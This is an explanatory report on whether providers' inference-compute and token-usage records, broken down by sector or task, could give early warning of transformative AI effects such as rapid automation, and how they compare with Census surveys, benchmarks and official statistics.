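# Inference compute by application as an early warning signal for transformative AI

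## Inference compute, tokens and transformative AI

Inference compute is the computation an AI model uses when it runs, for example to answer a question or summarize a contract. Providers, the companies that run models for others, measure it constantly because they charge customers for it and have to pay for the machines. Some economists and policy researchers think these measurements, sorted by application (what the AI is used for), might show a large change in the economy while it is still building up. For instance, if AI use in law firms doubled in a few months, the records might show it before the firms stopped hiring junior staff, and well before the change appeared in official statistics.

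An early warning signal is a measurement that changes before an event, early enough for people to act and reliably enough for them to believe it. It is not yet clear whether records of AI use meet that standard, and much of the evidence comes from the companies whose business the records describe.

### From prompt to bill

In training, a developer runs a large body of data through a model for weeks or months and adjusts its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. In inference, the parameters stay fixed and the model produces output for someone. The cost of training is a poor predictor of how customers will later use the model, whereas inference grows with every use. Companies now build separate hardware for inference. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference*, from August 2026, presents a chip the company designed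 for this purpose. Training and inference overlap somewhat, because current training methods include inference, with the model writing large numbers of trial answers.

Suppose an insurer's software sends a model a fifteen-page claim file to summarize. The provider's system first splits the file into tokens, the small pieces of text or other data that models read and write. In English, a token is often a short word or part of a longer one, so fifteen pages are roughly 10,000 tokens. The model processes this input and then writes its answer one token at a time, running through its parameters again for each. Suppose the output is 2,000 tokens, including the intermediate reasoning that many models write before they answer. A common rule of thumb is that each token takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter in use. A model that uses 100 billion parameters at a time would then perform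 roughly 2.4 quadrillion operations for this summary.

The insurer's bill, however, depends on the number of tokens rather than operations. Providers usually set one price for input tokens and a higher one for output. The Decoder's *Frontier Radar #3*, a survey of the token market in 2026, lists OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at $30 per million output tokens and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro at 87 cents. The insurer's 2,000 output tokens would cost six cents from OpenAI and less than a fifth of a cent from DeepSeek. For each request, the provider records the account, time, model, input and output token counts, and amount owed. These records are added up for the monthly invoice and do not normally include what the request was for.

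Consumers still usually pay a flat monthly fee, while businesses and developers increasingly pay by the token, according to Michigan Public's *AI tokens could become the kilowatt-hour of the AI age*, an NPR report from 2026. Agents are a large part of the reason. An agent is an AI system that carries out a job in many steps, such as reading files, calling other software, checking results and trying again, so one instruction can set off a long run of metered requests. Flat rates were affordable for providers because people use AI for only part of the day, but agents can run for hours. Microsoft (2026) told investors in July that it was moving from a charge per user to a charge per user plus consumption. By October, the number of customers on usage-based billing for Copilot, its AI assistant, had grown more than 75 percent in one quarter, according to *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026).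 Providers can count tokens under either arrangement, but usage billing probably makes the records more trustworthy because it gives paying customers a reason to dispute a wrong count.

The insurer's request involves three quantities that are easily confused. Token flow is the number of tokens that models process over a period. Inference spending is what customers pay for that processing, or what it costs a company that runs models for itself. Inference compute is the arithmetic that the models perform to process the tokens. Each can change without the others changing. Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing states that its model Claude Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by 40 percent compared with Opus 5, as reported in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026). A customer could therefore spend much less on the same work. Microsoft reported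 a fourfold increase in the throughput of its Copilot workloads since the start of the year, so use could rise a lot without a comparable rise in the number of machines.

### Two meanings of "application"

An AI application can be classified by the user's industry (sector) or by the work done (task). When a bank's programmers use AI to write code, the sector is finance and the task is software development. If the bank's token use tripled, a warning based on sector might raise concern about tellers and loan officers, when the jobs most exposed were the programmers'. A count by task would point to programming but would not show that the change was happening in banks.

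Existing measurements and proposals classify usage differently. *Counting AI*, a proposal from the Brookings Institution, would match usage to customers' standard industry codes, which gives a count by sector. Anthropic has sorted use of its API, through which other companies' software sends requests to its models, by kind of work. Software development accounted for nearly half of agents' calls to other software, The Decoder reports, while customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each accounted for only a few percent. Many of those developers presumably work in banks, shops and insurance companies, so a sector count would divide their usage among those industries. OpenAI's economists have used a division somewhere between the two, by department within a firm. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026) describes their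 study of 19 departments, in which engineering and IT staff used the large reasoning models more than administration or sales staff did. Department is a fair but imperfect guide to the task, since engineers also write emails.

### What there might be to warn about

Transformative AI means AI that changes the economy and society as much as the industrial revolution did. This definition depends on a system's effects, not its test scores or technical design, which is one reason to look for transformative AI in records of use. But the definition is too broad to be the target of a warning, so someone has to name a specific event to warn about.

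In *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025), Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, lists eighteen ways in which AI might first matter on a large scale. Several, such as brain emulation or a stronger democracy, would leave little trace in a token count. Three are more likely to show up there. The first is rapid automation of work, in which AI takes over people's tasks across an occupation or sector faster than workers and institutions can adjust. Forethought's version is mass unemployment and widening inequality. The second is faster AI research, in which AI systems do so much of the work of developing AI that progress speeds up, in the extreme case as an "intelligence explosion." The third is the spread of dangerous capabilities, also called capability diffusion, in which an ability such as making a biological weapon or breaking into protected computers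 passes from a few well-guarded models or users to many.

There is no reason to expect a single measure of inference compute to detect all of these. In the "turbocharged economy," one of several paths Forethought describes, agents take on increasingly ambitious tasks in many sectors, and large numbers of people lose their jobs before an intelligence explosion begins. Token use by sector should rise on that path, perhaps early. In the "silent intelligence explosion," AI has modest effects on the world until a breakthrough sets off very fast progress. Customers' token use by application could then show nothing unusual until the breakthrough, and the informative records would be those of AI companies' internal use. Forethought doubts that people should plan mainly for the silent path, partly because technology rarely advances in one large jump, but does not rule it out. Dangerous capabilities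 could also be hard to detect, because a handful of people misusing a model might need so few tokens by commercial standards that the total would barely change.

### How much AI use there is now

Google publishes the most regular figures. In October 2026 its parent company, Alphabet, announced that its APIs were processing nearly 32 billion tokens a minute. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, compares this with earlier quarters: 7 billion a minute in the third quarter of 2025, then just over 10 billion, 16 billion and 22 billion. The latest rate is equivalent to about 1.4 quadrillion tokens a month.

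That total leaves out Google's own products, which may be a large omission. In 2025 Google reported 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month across all its products and interfaces. Its API traffic in the third quarter of that year was 7 billion tokens a minute, or about 0.3 quadrillion a month. If Google counted both in the same way, more than three quarters of the tokens came from its own services. The Decoder cautioned at the time, in *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month*, that the 1.3 quadrillion figure reflected computing effort more than real use.

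Other large providers disclose less:

- Microsoft reported in July that four times as many customers of Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, were running at a trillion tokens a year as twelve months before. It gave neither the number of customers nor a total.
- Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, $17.0 billion of it in the third quarter. Its filing contains no token volumes, an omission that Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, want the US securities regulator to correct. They point out that oil and gas producers already have to report how much they produce and at what average price and cost.
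- OpenAI's December study gives growth rates. Between April 20 and November 22, weekly requests to its frontier models per active business user rose 3.5-fold, while all requests per user rose 1.4-fold. Anyone counting requests alone would have seen a fairly modest increase and missed the move to stronger models.

OpenRouter is an intermediary that gives developers access to hundreds of models from different companies. It was handling 137 trillion tokens a week in early September 2026, twenty times its level at the start of the year, according to EconoTimes' *Seven Crypto-Native AI Providers Processed 226 Billion Tokens a Day in October* (2026). Economists who studied OpenRouter's records up to April 2026 had a sample of 380 trillion tokens, or around 2 percent of monthly global use by the estimate in the NPR report. Multiplying the September figure by fifty would probably overestimate the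 world total, because OpenRouter grew twentyfold in a period when Google's API traffic roughly tripled, so its share has probably risen. Adding OpenRouter's tokens to Google's would count some tokens twice, since OpenRouter passes some requests on to Google's models.

None of these figures covers open-weight models that people run on their own machines. Anyone can download such a model's trained parameters, and no provider meters its use after that. China's government publishes a national token count, but the only data for the world as a whole are company figures that differ in coverage. These are enough to show that use is growing several-fold a year, but they would need to be broken down further to show which kinds of work account for the growth.

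### The argument in six premises

Brookings argues that a public "Generative AI Intensity Index," built from the token counts providers already keep, could serve as an "early warning system for labor transitions." Nicola Borri, Aleh Tsyvinski and Yukun Liu, the economists who wrote the OpenRouter study, have used token records to study financial markets, and Strauss and O'Reilly want standard token disclosures for investors. Extending the idea to AI research and dangerous capabilities would require inferring considerably more from the same data.

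Written out in full, the argument has six premises.

1. **A metered quantity tracks work done.** When tokens, spending or computation go up, AI is doing more work. This is not automatic: an agent that spends two hours getting a task wrong uses more tokens than one that gets it right in five minutes.
2. **Someone can assign that quantity to sectors and tasks.** The billing record identifies an account, and the purpose has to come from somewhere else.
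3. **It rises before the event, and sooner than surveys or benchmarks show it.** Benchmarks are standard tests of what models can do. A signal that arrives together with the survey results adds little to them.
4. **Companies will report it promptly and truthfully.** They would have to do so even when the figures are unwelcome to investors, customers or regulators.
5. **Reporting can protect people and firms without erasing the signal.** Usage records can reveal what a person is worried about or what a company is about to launch.
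6. **Governments can attach sensible action to it.** A warning that nobody can act on is only a statistic.

The argument needs all six premises to hold for the same event. They could well hold for one event and fail for another. For example, a provider may be able to tell that its customers' accounting work is growing but not know what someone does with a downloaded model. As a rough illustration, if each premise had an 80 percent chance of being true and the chances were independent, the chance of all six holding would be about 26 percent. In practice they are not independent, and meeting one can make another harder to meet. Coarser reporting protects a firm's secrets but makes it harder to see which tasks are growing, and once a government attaches consequences to a number, companies have a reason to keep it low.

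## What an early warning must do, and how surveys and benchmarks perform

Lead time is the interval between a usable signal and the event it warns of. Suppose a sector's token use starts rising in January, and its companies start cutting clerical jobs in September. Only the providers have the January figures until they publish them in March, and an analyst who distrusts a single reading waits until April for the next one. The lead time is then five months, although token use began rising eight months before the cuts.

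Lead time is of little use if the signal is unreliable. A signal's detection rate is the share of real events it detects in time, and a false alarm is a warning that no event follows. An analyst usually can't raise the detection rate without also getting more false alarms, because a lower alarm threshold picks up more chance fluctuations in the data as well as more real events.

Economists call an indicator leading if it changes before the event, coincident if it changes at the same time, and lagging if it changes afterwards. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, give data center construction as a leading indicator of demand for computing, because builders finish a data center before anyone installs the machines. They also say that with a technology like AI, models usually get better and cheaper first, then firms invest and adopt, and only then do productivity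 and employment change. Token records and surveys that ask firms whether they use AI both measure the middle stage, so token records do not necessarily give an earlier warning. They would do so only if they were published sooner or captured something about adoption that the surveys miss.

### Why most alarms could be false

In a hypothetical example, an agency monitors 20 sectors every month for five years, which gives 20 × 60 = 1,200 readings. Rapid automation begins six times in that period, and the agency's signal detects five of the six, or 83 percent. It also gives false alarms on 2 percent of the other 1,194 readings, or about 24. Only 5 of the 29 alarms, about one in six, are real.

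The signal in this example is fairly good, but most of its alarms are false because real events are rare. Even a small error rate across more than a thousand quiet readings produces more false alarms than there are real ones. Cutting the error rate to 0.5 percent would leave 6 false alarms alongside the 5 real ones. The agency could also wait for two alarms in a row, which would shorten its lead time by one month. This would remove nearly all the false alarms if errors were independent from month to month, but with token counts they probably would not be. A new model that writes longer answers could raise the count in all 20 sectors at once and keep it high.

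One in six is acceptable if an alarm only leads the agency to look more closely at hiring in the sector, but much less so if each alarm commits the government to large payments.

The real error rates are also unknown. In July 2026, Soto and colleagues judged the evidence consistent with a buildout phase and not with the onset of broad displacement, so there are few if any past events on which to test a signal. Even if there were six and a signal caught five, the 95 percent confidence interval for its true detection rate would run from about 36 percent to over 99 percent.

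### The Census Bureau's survey

Among existing sources, the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey is probably the hardest to improve on. The Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026) describes an annual sample of about 1.2 million employers, split into six panels. A different panel of roughly 200,000 receives the questionnaire every two weeks, so each business receives it every twelve weeks. Results come out quickly. The software developer Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, used answers about the two weeks ending October 4, 2026, which the bureau had published by October 22. Google, by comparison, announces its token figures about once a quarter.

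Businesses do not have to answer the Census Bureau's survey, and most don't. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports a response rate of around 10 percent, or some 117,000 businesses, for the most recent set of detailed AI questions. The Bureau adjusts for differences in response by state, sector and firm size, but that would not correct the results if firms that use AI answered more readily than similar firms that don't. The series is also missing six weeks of data, because the Bureau stopped collecting during the federal shutdown of autumn 2025 and will not collect the missing answers later.

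In November 2025, 17.3 percent of businesses had used AI in some business function in the previous two weeks. The figure was 24.6 percent by early October 2026 and 25.0 percent by November 1, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's compilation of the Census data. The national rate rises fairly smoothly, but the sector rates are noisier. In health care and social assistance, three successive surveys in early 2026 gave 21.6, 18.6 and 21.8 percent. One in seven of the sector's AI users probably did not stop and restart within a month. An agency that responded to every three-point increase would have raised a false alarm.

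The sector rates also leave out firms with establishments in several sectors, which count only toward the national rate. This defect is worse for anyone watching for automation, because such firms tend to be large, and large firms are the heaviest adopters. According to Willison's average of six surveys, about 41 percent of firms with at least 250 employees were using AI by autumn 2026.

The Census Bureau has twice added a supplement with more detailed questions. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a working paper on the second supplement, puts AI use at 18 percent of firms between November 2025 and January 2026. Weighting firms by employment, so that a company with 1,000 workers counts a hundred times as much as one with ten, raises the rate to 32 percent. Only 2 percent of the firms that use AI reported that it had reduced their employment. The share among all firms is probably closer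 to 0.4 percent, because firms that report no AI use skip that question.

*AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026) compares these answers with those from the winter of 2023–24. The share of firms reporting job cuts fell slightly, from 2.6 to 2.0 percent, and the share reporting job gains fell from 2.8 to 2.3 percent. Among firms where AI had taken over tasks from employees, however, the share reporting "a large number" of such tasks rose from 2.4 to 7.1 percent, and the share reporting a moderate number rose from 13 to 22 percent. These firms are only about a tenth of AI users. But a company would normally hand over tasks before it cut jobs, so this may be the survey's best leading indicator of automation. The Census Bureau has asked this question only twice, two years apart.

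### What a yes-or-no answer leaves out

An insurer would answer yes to the Census Bureau's main question about AI use if one manager polished emails with a chatbot, and would give the same answer a year later if AI agents were handling every claim.

Adoption surveys may have missed a large increase in AI use in 2026. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports AI use rates of 39.7 percent in information and 33.9 percent in finance and insurance in early May, neither significantly changed since December. Google's API traffic more than doubled between the last quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. Some of that growth came from other countries and from consumer apps, and Google does not publish it by sector. Still, the US adoption rate rose only from about 18 to 22 percent over the period, so much of the American growth probably came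 from firms that were already using AI, and an adoption survey would miss almost all of that growth.

The jobs question has the same weakness. The questionnaire for the Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* (2025) asks only whether AI increased, decreased or did not change total employment, so a company that cut one job gives the same answer as one that cut ten thousand. Counting by firm makes this worse, because firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9 percent of American firms but employ 56 percent of the workforce, according to figures in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026). If all of them cut jobs because of AI, the share of firms reporting cuts would rise by less than one percentage point. Weighting by employment corrects for the size of the firm but not the size of the cut. Tabarrok found that this weighting made essentially no difference to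 the latest results, so counting by firm does not yet seem to be missing a wave of cuts at large firms.

The working paper has some indirect evidence that depth of use matters. Firms that used AI in more business functions, and invested more in changing their operations for it, were more likely to report job cuts. This is a correlation, and firms already planning to shrink might also be keener on AI. But it suggests that measuring how much AI a firm uses would predict coming job losses better than asking whether it uses AI at all.

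Other surveys ask how often or how long people use AI. Allen, an economist at the Federal Reserve, cites a household survey in which 41 percent of workers had used generative AI for work as of November 2025, but only 12 percent had used it daily in the previous week. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries and found that they used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Hours are more informative than a yes or no, but they include only the time a person spends with the software. An agent that processes invoices overnight adds nothing to that time, though it may use more tokens than the whole accounts department does during the day. Allen says the price and quantity of tokens that users consume need more research.

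Surveys also differ on the level of adoption. For late 2025, Allen compares the Census figure of 18 percent of firms with 41 percent of workers in the household survey and with a survey of executives in which firms using AI employed 78 percent of the workforce. Much of the gap comes from what each survey counts, since a few large adopters employ many people. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, reports that more than half of businesses were paying for an AI product or service in September 2026, about twice the Census rate. These differences matter little to a warning system that follows one survey over time, provided the questions stay the same.

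The Census Bureau has changed the wording of its survey questions about AI. Until November 2025 it asked about AI in "producing goods or services." It then asked about any business function, and measured adoption jumped from about 10 to about 18 percent, which would have set off an automatic alarm. In October 2026, after an executive order, it replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence," adding the old name in brackets. That change seems to have done little harm, since the national rate was 24.6 percent in the last survey with the old wording and 24.2 percent in the first with the new.

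Surveys can also err in the other direction. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart of Census data that appeared to show large companies retreating from AI, with their rate of AI use falling from around 14 to 12 percent. When Willison redrew the chart a year later, using answers to the broader question, the rate for firms of the same size had risen from about 30 percent in February 2026 to about 40 percent in October. The figures can't be compared directly because the wording changed, but anyone who took the 2025 dip as the start of a decline was mistaken.

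Surveys have one strength on lead time, which is that respondents can report their plans. In the fourth quarter of 2025, just over 20 percent of businesses expected to be using AI within six months, and in the second quarter of 2026 just over 21 percent were using it. TechInformed reports this comparison from a working paper by the US Bureau of Economic Analysis. Earlier forecasts were worse. In 2023, businesses expected the share using AI to grow by more than 25 percent in six months, but it grew by 14 percent. The Census survey now gives roughly six months' notice of adoption. It is much less clear that anyone can predict the effect on jobs. In the study by Yotzov and colleagues, executives expected AI to reduce employment at their firms by 0.7 percent over three years, whereas employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5 percent.

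### Benchmarks

Developers can run a benchmark on the day they finish a model, before any firm has used it, so no survey or usage record can come earlier. But an economic effect may follow a high score within months, after years or never, and it is hard to tell which from the score.

Benchmarks also saturate, meaning the best models score so near the maximum that the test can no longer measure improvement. Soto and colleagues note that this happened quickly to early tests based on school and professional exams, and that harder tests of expert reasoning followed a similar path. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many disciplines, was meant to last longer. When Phan and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Humanity's Last Exam*, the best model scored 8 percent on the full set. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2 percent with tools, according to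 the company's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Allowing tools makes the comparison a little generous to the newer model, but the top score still closed about 70 percent of the gap to 100 percent in 22 months. An agency that had set its alarm at 50 percent in early 2025 would already have needed a new test and a new threshold, with no past event to help it choose that threshold.

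One way to avoid saturation is to measure the length of task a model can complete. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, estimates how long each task takes a human expert and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. This scale has no fixed maximum, though someone has to keep writing longer tasks. As of mid-2026, the length was doubling every several months. The tasks are mostly in software engineering and machine learning, so the measure provides little evidence about insurance or nursing. It also doesn't cover what a task would cost a firm or how much work it would take to fit the model into the firm's systems, and the firm has to know both.

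As warnings of job loss, benchmarks would therefore have a high detection rate but many false alarms. OpenAI announced in March 2023 that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam. A labor ministry that took this as notice of imminent layoffs at law firms would have been too early by an unknown number of years. Nearly three years later, 95.7 percent of the firms that answered the Census Bureau's question on AI and employment reported no change. Benchmarks are better suited to warning of dangerous capabilities, because a test can reveal an ability before anyone has misused it, and a government may prefer a false alarm to a missed threat.

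### Output and employment statistics

Official statistics record outcomes that people care about, such as unemployment, wages and output, but they do so late.

Part of the delay comes from the economy rather than from how it is measured. If AI has not yet changed output per worker, a flat productivity series is correct. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* argues that lasting effects of current language models would probably take years to appear in employment, output or productivity data, because earlier technologies showed their full effect only after businesses had reorganized around them.

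The rest of the delay comes from measurement. Before a new activity has its own line in the national accounts, statisticians have to agree on a definition, revise the classifications and collect data under them. The economists Coyle and Poquiz note that the 2025 revision of the international accounting standard introduces AI as a distinct asset. They expect that statisticians would still struggle to measure inputs that cross borders, changes in quality, and changes in how firms organize work. They recommend more detailed statistics based on tasks and outcomes, and usage records by task would provide something close to this.

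Output is especially hard to measure in services, where statisticians often infer it from revenue. If a law firm uses AI to review the same number of contracts at half the price, its revenue from that work halves, and its measured output falls unless the price index registers the full price cut. Soto and colleagues mention this distortion and add that AI's contribution may be spread over many industries that buy it as an input. They suggest watching for a widening gap in productivity growth between sectors with high and low exposure to AI. As of mid-2026, the trends in both groups had been fairly steady.

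Employment figures arrive sooner, monthly for the unemployment rate and weekly for new benefit claims, but it is hard to tell what caused a change in them. Equitable Growth's *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that natural disasters, economic disruptions and seasonal trends also affect both series, and that in some years most unemployed people did not apply for benefits. Studies of particular occupations and age groups can isolate AI's effect better than these totals can. In *The Double Whammy of AI for Official Statistics* (2026), Jarmin of the Census Bureau argues that the statistical system, which was not ready for the spread of computers in the 1990s, can now measure such changes closer to real time than ever before. He too considers it difficult to establish from surveys what AI has caused.

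### Would the first human-level systems be expensive to run?

There is also an argument, independent of how surveys and benchmarks perform, that spending on inference would show a change early. A model often does better on hard problems when it uses more computation, for instance by reasoning for longer or making many attempts and keeping the best. The first system able to do a whole job as well as a person might therefore need so much inference that it costs more than the person's salary. At first, only buyers with an unusual need would pay for it, such as a drug company racing a rival to a patent. Physical capacity would also limit wider use, since a data center can do only one percent as many tasks if each task needs a hundred times as much computation. Broad effects on employment would have to wait until the cost fell below ordinary wages, but the first buyers' spending would already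 appear in the providers' accounts.

AI prices may fall so fast that little time passes between a system first doing a job and doing it at the same cost as a person. If the system's cost starts at C, a person's cost is W, and the system's cost falls by a factor of f each year, the two costs are equal after log(C/W) / log(f) years. For a system that starts at ten times the human cost, this takes about two years if its cost falls threefold each year, and about eleven months at the roughly 13-fold annual fall that Epoch AI (2026) estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. Quarterly reporting, plus a second quarter to confirm the first, could use up half of those eleven months.

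However, even cheap systems take time to spread. Soto and colleagues distinguish the cost of inference from the cost of adjustment, which is the often high cost of building AI into a firm's own systems. Adjustment costs may not fall as fast as token prices, and they would give governments more time than the formula suggests.

A bigger weakness is that the early spending might be too small to notice. Suppose 1,000 of these systems are in use at $200,000 a year each. That is $50 million a quarter, or 0.3 percent of the $17.0 billion that Anthropic took in during the third quarter of 2026. Spending that small would be invisible in a company's total revenue, but it might stand out in a breakdown by task if the work were something like drug design, where there was little other spending. The argument therefore gives a reason to want records by application, but hardly any reason to watch the total.

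It also applies only to work that is expensive for AI at the start. The insurer's claim summary already costs six cents or less in output tokens, far less than a clerk's time. Short tasks like this have no expensive first phase to observe, so the warning would have to come from growth in volume.

| Source | What it registers first | How often it is updated | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau survey, main questions | Firms starting to use AI, or planning to within six months | Every two weeks | How much AI a firm uses; in the sector rates, firms that span several sectors |
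| Census Bureau survey, AI supplement | Tasks passing from employees to AI | Twice so far, two years apart | How many jobs a firm cut or added |
| Surveys of workers and executives | Time spent using AI, and expected effects on jobs | Quarterly at best | Work that agents do unattended |
| Benchmarks | New abilities, before anyone uses them | With each new model | Cost and adoption; further progress once scores approach the maximum |
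| Employment statistics | Changes in unemployment and benefit claims | Weekly or monthly | Whether AI was the cause |
| Output and productivity statistics | Gains across a whole sector | Quarterly | Better quality, and some price cuts in services |
| Providers' usage records | Heavier use by existing customers | Constantly inside the company, quarterly or irregularly in public | Usually the purpose of the work; models that people run on their own machines |

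## Tokens, spending or computation: choosing the unit

Usage records can serve as a warning of automation only if the quantity they track rises when AI does more work. That quantity could be tokens, spending or computation, but each can change a lot while the amount of work stays the same.

Suppose an insurer's office handles 10,000 claims a month. A model reads each file and drafts a decision, using 20,000 tokens per claim at an average price of $5 per million. The office uses 200 million tokens a month and pays $1,000. It then switches to a cheaper model that reasons at greater length and rereads the file several times, using 200,000 tokens per claim at $0.50 per million. Token use rises tenfold, but the bill is still $1,000 and the office handles the same 10,000 claims.

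In both periods, employees check and sign 90 percent of the drafted decisions, and the model closes the other 10 percent alone. After a year of good results, the insurer lets the model close 80 percent alone. The model still reads the same files and writes the same drafts, so token use and spending stay the same. But 7,000 more claims a month now close without an employee checking them. If each check took ten minutes, employees do nearly 1,170 fewer hours of checking a month, equal to about seven full-time jobs.

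| Each month | Old model | New model | New model, fewer checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims handled | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Tokens | 200 million | 2 billion | 2 billion |
| Spending | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Claims closed without a person | 1,000 | 1,000 | 8,000 |

An agency tracking tokens would have raised an alarm when the office changed models but missed the change that affected jobs, and one tracking spending would have missed both. Real cases are probably less extreme, because an insurer that trusts a model with more decisions may also give it more to do, or pay for a second model to check the first. Usage would then rise, but the size of the increase would depend more on how the insurer sets up its software than on how many people it still needs.

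### Token inflation

Providers return a token count with each answer, so customers can keep their own records. More tokens usually mean more work when one model does one job over a few weeks, but the connection is much weaker over a year because the number of tokens per task changes. *The U.S. Needs A Generative AI Intensity Index* (New, Meyjes and Carson, 2025), a paper from the policy group SeedAI, calls this "token inflation."

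The number of tokens per answer depends partly on the reasoning that models write first. Providers often hide this reasoning from the customer, and a new model or a changed setting can make it much longer. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) uses an estimate that models' responses to benchmark questions become about 2.2 times as long each year.

Agents inflate token counts further by rereading. *(KV) Cache Rules Everything Around Me* (Diogo, 2026) explains that the model rereads the whole record so far at each step, and the result of the step makes the record longer. Suppose an agent starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and files, and each step adds 1,000. After 50 steps the model has processed about 1.7 million input tokens, although the record it read at the 50th step was only 59,000 tokens long. After 100 steps it has processed almost 6 million. Doubling the number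 of steps uses about three and a half times as many tokens because the later steps reread a longer record. The model also rereads failed attempts at every later step, since they stay in the record.

OpenRouter's *Cache is Crucial* (2026) reports that just under 90 percent of the tokens agents used on its service in September 2026 were input that the model had already processed, up from about 60 percent in January. Output, including reasoning, made up around 1 percent, compared with 12 percent when people used the models directly. Agents first used more tokens than people in early February, and by the end of September they were using seven times as many. Much of OpenRouter's twentyfold growth in 2026 must therefore have come from models reprocessing the same text.

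The size of a token can change when a developer replaces the tokenizer, the part of an AI system that splits text into tokens. When Anthropic moved from Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.7, it warned customers that the same text could become up to 1.35 times as many tokens. The Decoder's *First token counts reveal Opus 4.7 costs significantly more than 4.6* reports a developer's measurements, which averaged 1.325 times for material from real programming sessions and reached 1.47 for technical documentation. A customer who changed only the model version could therefore appear to be using a third more AI, and would also have paid a third more because the price per token was the same for both models.

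These effects make comparisons of token counts over long periods very hard to interpret. China's official count rose from roughly 100 billion tokens a day at the start of 2024 to 140 trillion in March 2026, a 1,400-fold increase (Tech Wire Asia, 2026). Much of the increase was surely new use, but the total doesn't show how much came from longer reasoning and rereading instead.

### Falling prices and the real cost of a token

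Customers record spending in their books, and providers record it as revenue. Spending has a clear advantage over tokens because a firm will not usually keep paying for AI that does nothing useful. However, rapid price changes make spending harder to interpret.

In June 2026 OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Luna, a small model for cheap bulk work, at $1 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens. Five weeks later it cut both prices by 80 percent (Woolf, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*). A customer who used Luna for the same work before and after the cut would have spent 80 percent less. An analyst who had only the revenue figures might have concluded that the customer was using much less AI.

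The estimate that AI gets about 13 times cheaper each year comes from *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), published by the research group Epoch AI in September. Roodman and Bye tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, and found that it fell by about 47 percent a quarter. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question, and just under 18 months later Luna could do it for $0.0004. If the $0.0004 figure uses Luna's price after it was cut, that single pricing decision accounts for a factor of five in the 725-fold drop.

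The rate of decline also depends on the task and on how new the ability is. Roodman and Bye found annual declines of 7- to 10-fold on game-based puzzles and 16- to 19-fold on mathematics. The cost of reaching a given score falls about 75-fold a year when models first achieve it, but 4.7-fold a year two years later. Earlier estimates varied even more widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one of 3.23-fold a year for a mathematics competition and others of up to 1,000-fold for some levels of performance. Anyone converting spending into a quantity of work has to choose among these rates, and the choice could easily matter more than the spending data.

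Few customers' bills fall 13-fold, because many customers move to a better model when one comes out. GPT-5.6 Sol, the larger model OpenAI announced alongside Luna, cost the same as its predecessor. A law firm whose spending stays flat for a year may be doing the same work with a better model, or it may be doing 13 times as much of that work as it did a year ago.

List prices are also a poor guide to what agents' tokens cost. When a provider has processed a piece of text once, it can store the intermediate results and reuse them when the same text comes back. This is called caching, and it saves most of the computation. OpenRouter works through an example with Claude Sonnet 5, which in October 2026 had list prices per million tokens of $2 for new input, $10 for output and $0.20 for cached input. Out of a typical million tokens used by an agent, 87 percent are cached, 12 percent are new input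 and 1 percent are output, so the cost is

0.87 × $0.20 + 0.12 × $2 + 0.01 × $10 ≈ $0.51.

Without caching, the same million tokens would cost $2.08. If 60 percent were cached, as in January, and output were still 1 percent, they would cost about $1.00. Better caching alone could therefore have halved an agent user's bill between January and September, with no change in list prices or in the work. These figures leave out the fee that some providers charge for storing cached text.

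Subscriptions also weaken the connection between spending and use. A firm that pays a flat monthly fee per employee spends the same whether its staff use AI once a week or all day, and free use adds nothing to spending. Large customers often negotiate private discounts, so even an exact token count multiplied by published prices would not give their actual bill.

### Computation

The provider, or the cloud company whose machines it rents, knows how much computation the machines perform, but customers normally don't. Outsiders can estimate the total from chip sales and electricity use, so computation is harder for a provider to misreport than tokens or spending.

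Such estimates do not show what the computation was used for. Korinek and McKelvey found so little data on how American AI companies divide computation between inference and research that they assumed an equal split. A breakdown by application would be even harder to produce, because one chip usually processes many customers' requests together. To divide its computation among banks, hospitals and law firms, a provider would probably have to count their tokens.

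Better chips and better models also change how much useful output a given amount of arithmetic produces. When a model writes text one token at a time, its speed depends heavily on how fast the chip moves data in and out of memory. Epoch AI has built an index of inference performance that includes memory and the connections between chips. Its *Our latest work* reports that, by this index, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. If the claims office's new model used a tenth as many parameters for each token as the old one, a tenfold rise in tokens would leave the office's computation about the same. Caching would then reduce that computation.

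### Token leaderboards at Amazon and Meta

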